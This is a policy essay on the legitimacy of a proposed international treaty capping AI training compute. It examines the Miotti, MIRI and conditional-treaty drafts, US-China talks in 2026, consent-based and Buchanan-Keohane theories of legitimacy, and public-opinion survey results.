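# What would make an international treaty on AI computing power legitimate: state control, licences, ledgers and domestic law

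## What a compute treaty would regulate, and where talks stand

A compute treaty is a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the large-scale computing that goes into advanced AI. "Compute" means the computing work or the capacity to do it. No such treaty is in force, but several research groups have published drafts since 2023. Their main worry is that companies and countries racing each other will build systems nobody can control. Many also worry about misuse, such as making biological weapons.

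Writing a limit on computing into a treaty is easier than making the treaty legitimate. A treaty that limits how much computing a company in California or Beijing may do needs a justified claim to make such rules, and the people affected need to believe that the claim is justified. The treaty could gain legitimacy in four ways. In a state-managed process, governments decide on and carry out a treaty task, such as finding undeclared chips. A licence gives a named holder prior permission to do something, such as train a large model, on stated conditions, and the authority that granted it can withdraw it. A ledger is a running record of chips, their use or official decisions, built so that others can check it. An implementing law is domestic legislation that turns a state's promise to other states into binding rules for its own companies, citizens and officials.

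### Why the drafts count computing work

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers run the training on thousands of linked AI chips, which are specialised processors. The drafts use one of these chips, Nvidia's H100, as a yardstick. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would perform 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) in a little over two days.

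More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, so most proposals set a compute threshold above which some duty or ban applies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and describe the threshold as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

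A model's capability also depends on other things, above all its training data and the algorithms that process that data, but compute is the easiest for a government to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Compute is detectable because a big training run needs a physical site that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a few firms make the advanced chips, and states can withhold them through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable, since operations can in principle be counted. A good algorithm, by contrast, can be sent by email. According to earlier work cited by Scholefield and colleagues, there is also no objective or standard measure of the amount and quality of training data.

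Each of these advantages is weaker in practice. The existing thresholds in Europe and the United States relied on companies' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on those figures anywhere. Meters built into the chips could provide one, but engineers have not produced a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them. Power readings can reveal a large computing site, but not whether its machines are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

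A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, and the link between the two is an observed pattern that could weaken. Algorithms also keep improving, so the same capability needs less compute each year. Almost every draft therefore includes a procedure for revising its thresholds, so someone must have the power to revise them.

### Miotti's global cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early full text of such a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under it, states would prohibit all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, both military and civilian. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would report the location and size of their large stocks of advanced chips, and would meet every year in Geneva to review the upper limit.

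The Miotti draft was legally weak because the parties (the states that agree to be bound) would promise only to negotiate an international agency in good faith, so at the start no treaty agency would exist to check their reports. Its definition of FLOP is also outdated, since it counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas developers now train mostly with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A company's lawyer could argue that a huge modern training run contains hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines them, and so falls below the ban's numerical limit. The later If Anyone Builds It draft closes that gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

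### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation whose staff have long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its governance team published a far more elaborate plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the coalition's authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

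The plan would also bar anyone outside monitored facilities from keeping a cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is meant to exempt hobbyists and small laboratories while covering any cluster that could matter. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size is a poor way to break the ban. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so an owner below the chip limit could carry out an unmonitored run that legally required approval.

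Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because some owners would refuse to join and the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. Once the chips were in known places, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to them.

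The most contentious part is that parties would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, something that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the runs the treaty allows would by then be as dangerous as the runs it bans. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But their argument is hard to reject for anyone who wants a fixed cap to last, and it means that a durable compute treaty may have to govern what scientists are allowed to work on, a much larger claim to authority than a limit on machines.

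An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The rationale is that these two countries host most frontier AI development and that a small council can change the rules quickly, though this does little to reassure the states left out. The If Anyone Builds It draft, which shares most of the numbers, instead gives five council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected by region. It also adds a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model, and applies it to any training of a model that predates the treaty.

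The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have made it illegal to train two models that were near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Ordinary law has set higher thresholds and lighter requirements. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, and then imposes duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

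There seem to be no reliable public compute figures for the leading models of late 2026. Ansari reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that pace held, the largest runs are now some four times bigger than when the MIRI team wrote, and the ban would be correspondingly more restrictive. It would still leave existing models in use, since Scher and colleagues want to stop new training but keep current applications. Miotti's text also covered possession and use, so, read literally, it would make it unlawful to keep a copy of DeepSeek-R1.

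The halt would last until researchers could show they know how to make such systems safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They say the political will for their plan does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

### A treaty with conditions

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a milder approach that would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that several countries have set up to test AI models, could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

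Here the compute figure decides only who gets audited. People would have to judge the rest using poor tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score, that nobody can foresee every dangerous capability, and that Britain's own institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help anyone build a bioweapon, but one that can answer them may still be harmless. Righetti wants tests convincing enough that a dangerous result would persuade the public and policymakers to act. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would require developers to prove safety first.

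If the institutes must prove danger, a company can dispute every pause order, and today's tests would often give it good grounds. If developers must prove safety, today's tests may be unable to clear anyone, which would turn the conditional treaty into a ban in practice. A flat cap avoids this dispute but is crude. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model; they set their cap low because they think setting it too high could be fatal. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues surveyed, the lowest regulatory threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Some of that spread comes from differences in what each threshold triggers, but a state asked to give up an industry at 10^24 could fairly ask why the limit shouldn't be 10^25.

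Some of the surveyed plans add a further tier, in which only a joint international laboratory may train the largest models.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China talk about AI risk more than they did a year ago. Neither has accepted a binding limit on compute.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw no major breakthrough on technology, though an AI safety protocol was under discussion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed part of the interest in a protocol to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability. She said Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms would have such tools while Chinese networks remained vulnerable.

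In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, China's Commerce Ministry announced, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders' summit in Washington later that month produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise of further talks in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council describing the deal in nearly the same words, though the American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Miotti's treaty had included a hotline between leaders, so one very small part of the early drafts now has a diplomatic counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As late as 17 November, neither government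 had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is not clear from public reports whether the November talks took place.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They still disagreed about civilian AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle it. It also reported that the Chinese account of the meeting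 described no specific safety mechanism. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The United States already imposes compute controls on China, and Chinese officials would have reason to read any American proposal for a joint cap with that in mind.

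### What the companies have proposed

People inside the industry have also pressed for some kind of limit. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

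The fullest plan came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise its international part as a series of increasingly difficult agreements. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, followed by a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The hardest is a deal to limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty roughly matches the testing agreement but adds a power to halt. The MIRI draft is closest to the hardest agreement.

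Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent, and he argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise says that pacing does not mean stopping. Scher and colleagues would answer that a modest slowdown helps only if the safety problem is also modest, and nobody can yet know whether it is.

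Companies can also act without a treaty, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settle and publish the terms. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation between governments and companies "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in objection that the plan would let a handful of powerful laboratories in one country agree on the standards and on how fast everyone may go, protected by a waiver from competition law.

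## What it means for a treaty to be legitimate

Aidan Gomez objected to who would set the pace under the laboratories' plan. His complaint is about legitimacy because it would stand even if the laboratories chose a sensible pace. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two meanings of the word. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to issue rules and to penalise breaking them or reward keeping them. It has perceived legitimacy if people widely believe it has this right.

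A right to rule matters most when somebody thinks a rule is wrong. Suppose a laboratory's scientists have good evidence that a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit, would be harmless. If the only reason to obey the treaty were that its rules are wise, they would have no reason to obey it in this case. A legitimate treaty gives them some reason to hold back anyway, much as a club member who agreed to follow the rules has a reason to keep one he finds pointless. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason. A compute treaty would depend heavily on such reasons, because many of the developers it stopped would believe, perhaps rightly, that the limit was wrong.

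Legitimacy also differs from legality and effectiveness. A treaty is legal if states made it and officials apply it by the procedures set out in law. It is effective if it achieves its purpose. In *The uses and abuses of legitimacy in international law*, Thomas (2014) argues that international lawyers have misused the word "legitimacy" because they have examined it too little. He distinguishes legal, moral and social legitimacy, which correspond roughly to legality, normative legitimacy and perceived legitimacy.

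Real institutions often have one of these qualities without another. The UN's old Commission on Human Rights was legal, and governments elected its members by the proper procedure. But Libya chaired it in 2003, and by 2006 the notorious abusers among its members had discredited it. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 is the usual example of the reverse. The Security Council never authorised it, and an independent international commission later judged it illegal but legitimate. People may also obey rules whose authority they don't accept. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, gives the example of Iraq, which might obey the Security Council out of fear while other states accepted its right to decide.

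Perceived legitimacy can rise even when the institution itself hasn't changed. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which some people read a hypothetical statement that the International Monetary Fund's actions on financial crises benefit everyone equally. They then expressed more confidence in the Fund than people who had read nothing, although the Fund had become no fairer. Perceived legitimacy could also fall if a false rumour spread that a scrupulous treaty agency's inspectors were passing chip designs to a rival country. The agency would then lose much of its ability to rule, even though it still had the right to.

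Bodansky warns that defining legitimacy as whatever makes people comply without force is circular, because "legitimate treaties get obeyed" would then be true by definition. Whether belief in an institution's authority makes people obey it is a question of fact. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's research as evidence that it does, and the legal scholar Alan Hyde as a critic of earlier attempts to prove it.

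### Where legitimacy might come from

The obvious source of a treaty's legitimacy is the consent of the states that join it. The essay *Kosovo to Kadi* (2014) treats agreed procedures for giving consent as a plausible basis for the authority of treaties, but a less plausible one for customary law, the unwritten rules that develop from what states do.

But only governments consent to a treaty, and it affects many more people than those in government. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. As Dellmuth and colleagues summarise him, the Union could earn its authority through democratic participation by the people (input) or by solving problems for the people (output). In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies makes an input argument that attempts to govern AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash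 unless the people affected help to shape decisions.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added throughput, the process between input and output. She judges it by how well it works and how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation it is. In a later chapter, *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she argues that throughput is indispensable but no substitute for input or output.

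Under the MIRI draft, for example, a university would need approval to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Input legitimacy concerns whether the people affected had any say in that rule. Throughput legitimacy concerns whether officials hear the university's case, give reasons for their decision and treat the university as they would treat a big company. Output legitimacy concerns whether the whole approval system prevents dangerous models.

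It is hard to base a compute treaty's legitimacy on its results. If the treaty holds and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say it worked, opponents will say there was never any danger, and the outcome won't show who is right. The downsides will be much easier to see, and include cancelled models, idle data centres and perhaps slower medical research. Officials could report lesser results, such as how many of the world's AI chips they had located. But because nobody can observe the treaty's main benefit, its legitimacy has to depend more on participation and procedure than that of a fisheries treaty, whose members can measure fish stocks.

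### The argument from consent

Set out in steps, the case from consent is short:

1. States may bind themselves by agreement.
2. This state agreed to the compute treaty.
3. Therefore its people have a duty to comply.

The first premise is legally sound, since any recognised government can commit its state, however it came to power. It is weaker as a moral claim. Many governments do not represent their people and systematically violate their rights, and Buchanan and Keohane point out that such a government has no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent could still be defended as a way to protect weak states against strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this gives tyrannies a veto, and that weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than inside them.

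Later changes to the rules need not undermine this premise, because states can agree in advance to be outvoted. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties can adjust the controls if they represent majorities of both developed and developing countries. Bodansky finds nothing in international law against such arrangements. Future generations are a harder problem. A treaty is useful partly because its promises outlive the government that made them, but today's voters have no obvious right to decide for voters not yet born. The premise is easier to accept if parties can leave, or if the treaty lapses unless they renew it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest periodic reaffirmation as one way to keep consent current.

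Whether the second premise is true depends on who counts as the state and what it agreed to. A dictator's signature is legally sufficient, and a weaker state may sign only because refusing would harm it too much. In either case, it means little to say that the state agreed. The bigger problem for a compute treaty is that its rules will have to change. Bodansky distinguishes general consent to an institution's rule-making procedures from specific consent to a particular rule. Under many recent environmental treaties, an amendment to a technical annex takes effect for every party that does not opt out. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a rapid procedure for amending its lists of controlled chemicals. Usually ministers decide whether to object, so a new standard can take effect without a vote in parliament.

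General consent to a treaty might have to cover limits much stricter than those first approved. Suppose the MIRI draft's restriction on research failed, better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and the council lowered the cap to match. After ten years the cap would be 59,000 times lower, at about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at half speed can perform in under ten hours. A parliament that had voted to limit a few large companies would by then have agreed to limit anyone who owns one such chip. People who came of age during those ten years would not have consented to either the original limit or the stricter one.

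The argument also depends on an unstated premise that a state's agreement binds everyone in it. Alexander Hamilton described treaties as "agreements between sovereign and sovereign". That is roughly right for treaties about borders or alliances, but modern regulatory treaties effectively govern individuals. Bodansky gives the example of Marpol, the convention on pollution from ships. National laws formally govern what people do, but in practice the treaty sets the standards.

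The MIRI draft would apply to a woman who keeps seventeen H100 chips in a warehouse. If she lives under a dictatorship, her government's consent to the treaty doesn't amount to her own. If she lives in a democracy, she voted for a legislature, which approved the treaty, which created a council, whose staff make decisions about her chips. Buchanan and Keohane think that popular control eventually becomes nominal in a chain like this. Every power to change the rules later weakens that control further.

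People not yet born have agreed neither to a halt that might last decades nor to the race that would continue without one, so consent cannot decide between the two. A case on their behalf has to rest on their interests and on leaving them able to change the rules.

Consent explains well why China or the United States may complain if the other cheats, but much less well why a researcher in either country should obey a rule she thinks is mistaken.

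### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Counting only the consent of democratic states would be an improvement, in Buchanan and Keohane's view, but democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Worldwide democracy is no way out, because there is no global public to take part in it. They propose a standard with several parts:

- the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights;
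- minimal moral acceptability, meaning that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights;
- comparative benefit, meaning that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better;
- institutional integrity, meaning that its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals;
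- what they call epistemic virtues, meaning that it gives outsiders reliable information, justifies its main policies in public, and allows critics to challenge its goals and the terms of its accountability.

On Buchanan and Keohane's view, an undemocratic government's signature confers no legitimacy on a treaty. If a compute treaty began with the United States and China, China's signature would therefore not help to make it legitimate. But the treaty would do very little good without China, so China's membership would have to count towards its legitimacy under the criterion of comparative benefit instead.

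A compute cap would easily meet the test of minimal moral acceptability, because it threatens none of the rights that Buchanan and Keohane treat as agreed. These are physical security, subsistence, and liberty, which means at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. But the test is undemanding. Opponents of the MIRI draft will care most about police searches and limits on what scientists may study, and the list includes neither privacy nor free inquiry.

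A treaty's comparative benefit depends partly on how dangerous the training it restricts is. If training runs above 10^24 FLOP could lead to human extinction, hardly any other institution could offer as much benefit as one that prevented them. If the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten would prevent the same harms and let useful work continue, the flat ban loses much of its claim to legitimacy. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about the treaty's legitimacy, however good its procedures are.

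Integrity is easier to judge from a record of enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An agency policing AI computing power would fail in the same way if it overlooked an illegal training run in California or Hangzhou but shut one down in São Paulo. An institution also lacks integrity if its practices predictably defeat its purpose. A fixed cap on computing power would do this once better algorithms made smaller runs just as dangerous.

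Openness would probably be the hardest standard for a compute treaty to meet. Inspectors would see model designs and security weaknesses, and publishing some discoveries about algorithms would spread the knowledge the treaty was meant to contain. Buchanan and Keohane set a very strong presumption in favour of transparency but allow institutions to rebut it. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer may fairly assume the worst. A treaty agency would have to justify each kind of secrecy and offer substitutes. For instance, when it could not publish what it found, it could publish how many sites it searched and on what grounds.

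Legitimacy is deliberately a weaker standard than justice, because there would be no treaty if every government insisted on the threshold it thought best. A government that would have chosen a threshold of 10^25 FLOP can support a legitimate treaty that sets it at 10^24, while still preferring 10^25.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it meets, but the tests are not absolute. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail on moral acceptability, benefit or integrity and still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if it had the means and the will to correct the fault. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone will be quick to invoke this exception, and could use it to excuse almost anything. The main safeguard is the requirement to correct the fault, which means that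 a council that claimed emergency powers would need to be working to give them up.

The standard may also be too lenient for this case, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that generally do not wield coercive power. In *The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law* (2007), Bodansky recommends considering how much authority an institution exercises, of what type and over which issues. By that measure, a treaty under which police search for chips and some research is forbidden needs a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that can only pause a particular model.

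### A treaty nobody enforces and a pact nobody knows about

Suppose 180 parliaments ratify a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP after open debate, but no government enforces it and companies carry on as before. Now suppose instead that there is no public treaty, but the American and Chinese intelligence agencies secretly agree to find and stop every such run in the world, and they succeed for ten years.

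If legitimacy requires only lawful state consent, the public treaty is fully legitimate. The secret pact has at most the consent of two governments, which gives them no right over a data centre in France. In Scharpf's terms, the treaty has only input legitimacy and the pact has only output legitimacy, so anyone who thinks results are sufficient has to endorse the pact. Neither has throughput legitimacy in Schmidt's sense, because the treaty's procedures never operate and the pact's, though efficient, are closed, unaccountable and without consultation.

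Perceived legitimacy depends on what the public knows about the treaty. People may have confidence in it for years before they notice that nothing has happened. If they have never heard of it, they consider it neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane's criteria count against both the treaty and the pact. The treaty provides no benefit, and the gap between what its parties promised and what they do is about as wide as it could be. The pact provides the benefit, but no legislature can review it and no outsider can correct it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that more public discussion can remedy the problems of too much openness, whereas the public has no democratic response to what officials do in secret. Their exception for cases where the alternatives are grim might cover the pact for a while, if the people running it were preparing to make it public.

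Many people would still rather live under the pact, which is reasonable if the danger is real. A company that discovered the danger might have a good moral reason to stop its own run, because the run could kill people. But the agencies' order would add nothing to that reason, and a company with sound evidence that its run was safe would have no duty to defer to the agencies.

### What the public accepts

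Dellmuth and colleagues tested whether people care about how an international body works or what it achieves. In autumn 2016 the polling company YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The treatment groups read one favourable sentence about the UN or the International Monetary Fund and rated their confidence in that organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The sentences described either procedure or performance, and each type had a democratic, a technocratic (efficient or effective) and a fair version. The table gives the average rise in confidence over the control group.

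| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.425 (meets in public) | 0.460 (responds on time) | 0.256 (all countries have an equal say) |
| Performance | 0.528 (strengthens democracy in affected countries) | 0.368 (its actions are effective) | 0.383 (benefits everyone equally) |

All six effects are statistically significant. The three sentences about procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three about performance by 0.43, which suggests that both matter. Giving all countries an equal say had the smallest effect, but governments left off a treaty's council would probably care about it much more than these respondents did.

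Half a point on such a scale is a small effect, though Dellmuth and colleagues consider it substantial because the largest effect is about the size of the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. They also expect repeated exposure in real life to have a larger effect than a single sentence, but it could have a smaller one. A rating that someone gives moments after reading a compliment is a poor guide to whether she would accept a burdensome ruling years later.

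The results also varied with the organisation's subject. For the International Monetary Fund, every sentence raised confidence except the one about equal say. Only the two democratic sentences did so for the Security Council, and none did for the UN's work on climate change, although these smaller comparisons make a real effect harder to detect. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) used the same survey and added regional bodies such as the European Union and the African Union. The effects then ranged from 0.241 to 0.419, but none was significant for the regional bodies alone. Because the respondents were the same, this does not independently confirm the earlier result. One explanation Dellmuth and Tallberg offer for the climate finding is that people already approve of the purpose and so care less about how the organisation works. If so, the public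 would care more about the details of a compute treaty the more people disputed its purpose.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. Their preferences for rules written by governments rather than firms, and for international rather than national rules, were about a quarter as large.

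The two countries that a compute treaty most needs differ from these averages. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation. In China, even the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Across the whole sample, support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace, so a compute treaty might get more public support as arms control than as industrial regulation.

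None of this shows public support for a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation, but not about slowdowns, compute thresholds or inspectors. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so much of the support was for regulating AI in some form. A question about slowing AI down would still leave out most of what a treaty involves. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working on site beside laboratory and data-centre staff, examining the hardware and questioning employees. Someone may want AI to slow down but object to such inspections. Others may accept the inspectors but reject a council of two countries, or accept both only if China stops first. If a different fifth of the public rejects each of three such features, each feature has 80 per cent support, but only 40 per cent of the public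 supports the whole treaty.

Public opinion may also change. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky and unpredictable lean more towards safety, and they compare this with nuclear power, where public attitudes have shifted sharply after major events. Support that rose after an AI accident might not last through a halt of several decades. Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, reviewed surveys from many countries and found that people's judgements depend on how transparent, fair and accountable they think the arrangements are, how well the arrangements perform, and who gains and loses. Survey respondents can judge very little of this until a treaty text sets a threshold and lists the governments that can change it.

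## Who decides, and who is bound without a say

In the MIRI draft, only the United States and China could permanently change the thresholds. They would start as the sole members of the Executive Council, which would set policy and the budget, appoint and be able to dismiss the head of the treaty agency, and decide whether surprise inspections go ahead. Both would have to agree before the council did anything new, and either could veto the agency's decisions. They could invite other parties to join their debates but not to vote. With few exceptions, states that stayed out of the treaty would get no AI chips.

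### The case for a council of two

Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China are both indispensable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises American chip controls, also calls companies in the two countries "far and away the global leaders" in frontier models.

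They also argue that a rule can be changed faster when fewer governments have to agree, which matters because a new algorithm can make a threshold obsolete with little warning. Even two governments can find it hard to agree. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI unlikely.

Being indispensable is a good reason to give each power a veto, since neither will let others outvote it on what it sees as a matter of survival, but it does not justify denying every other country a vote. By the draft's own account, other countries are hard to do without too. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print them. Scher and colleagues say that states with leverage over AI development may join the council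 later. A country with neither models nor machines has no such leverage, but it still has a claim to a say because the rules would apply to it.

The draft already has a faster procedure for urgent changes, which weakens the argument from speed. When waiting would be dangerous, the head of the agency can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the limits on research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs approval from the council, whose fifteen governments can vote within that time.

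The number of vetoes slows a council down more than the number of members does. Suppose each government, deciding independently, supports a sensible change nine times out of ten. With two vetoes the change passes 81 per cent of the time, with five 59 per cent, and with fifteen only 21 per cent. If only the United States and China hold vetoes and thirteen other members decide by majority, the figure returns to about 81 per cent. Real governments don't decide independently, and thirteen states with a shared grievance could block a change together, but the cause would be a political dispute, not the size of the council.

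A council of two can also fail in the kind of emergency it was designed for. An emergency limit lapses after a month if either government objects, and Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to suspect each other of hiding chips.

### What everyone else would sign

A French company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is large enough to need approval, must show the treaty agency all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site, and either can refuse or demand changes. The article does not limit their grounds for refusing. The French government has no such power over a run in California. The agency must also pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, whose companies are the French firm's main competitors.

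Surprise inspections are just as lopsided. Any party may ask for one, but the council must approve it unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Gansu. France would have to open a site near Lyon within 24 hours, though it could object to particular inspectors. The two powers, unlike Kenya, can partly make up for a blocked inspection with their own intelligence services.

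The precedents cited in the draft's notes give states a much more equal say than the draft does. The draft takes its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Its Executive Council is meant to emulate the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members, 22 of them elected by the wider membership, and none has a veto. The notes also cite the American-Soviet missile treaties, which left everything to two governments, but those governments were limiting only their own missiles.

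Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, without signing the treaty, declare itself bound by it, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then have to follow rules set by a council on which China, which claims the island, would have a veto.

The article on the council gives other parties no power to elect or remove its members. A party that left in protest would become a non-party and lose its supply of chips. Accountability requires someone who can judge the decision-makers and impose consequences on them, and in this design the United States and China could do that only to each other.

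### When pressure spoils consent

A state that signs a treaty to keep its chip supply has legally consented to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state joined because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Some governments wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but the conference that drafted the convention instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

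Morally, it matters whether a state is being offered a treaty or threatened into it. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the state worse off than it would otherwise have been, and an offer if not. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that this baseline is ambiguous, because it could mean what would in fact have happened or what ought to have happened.

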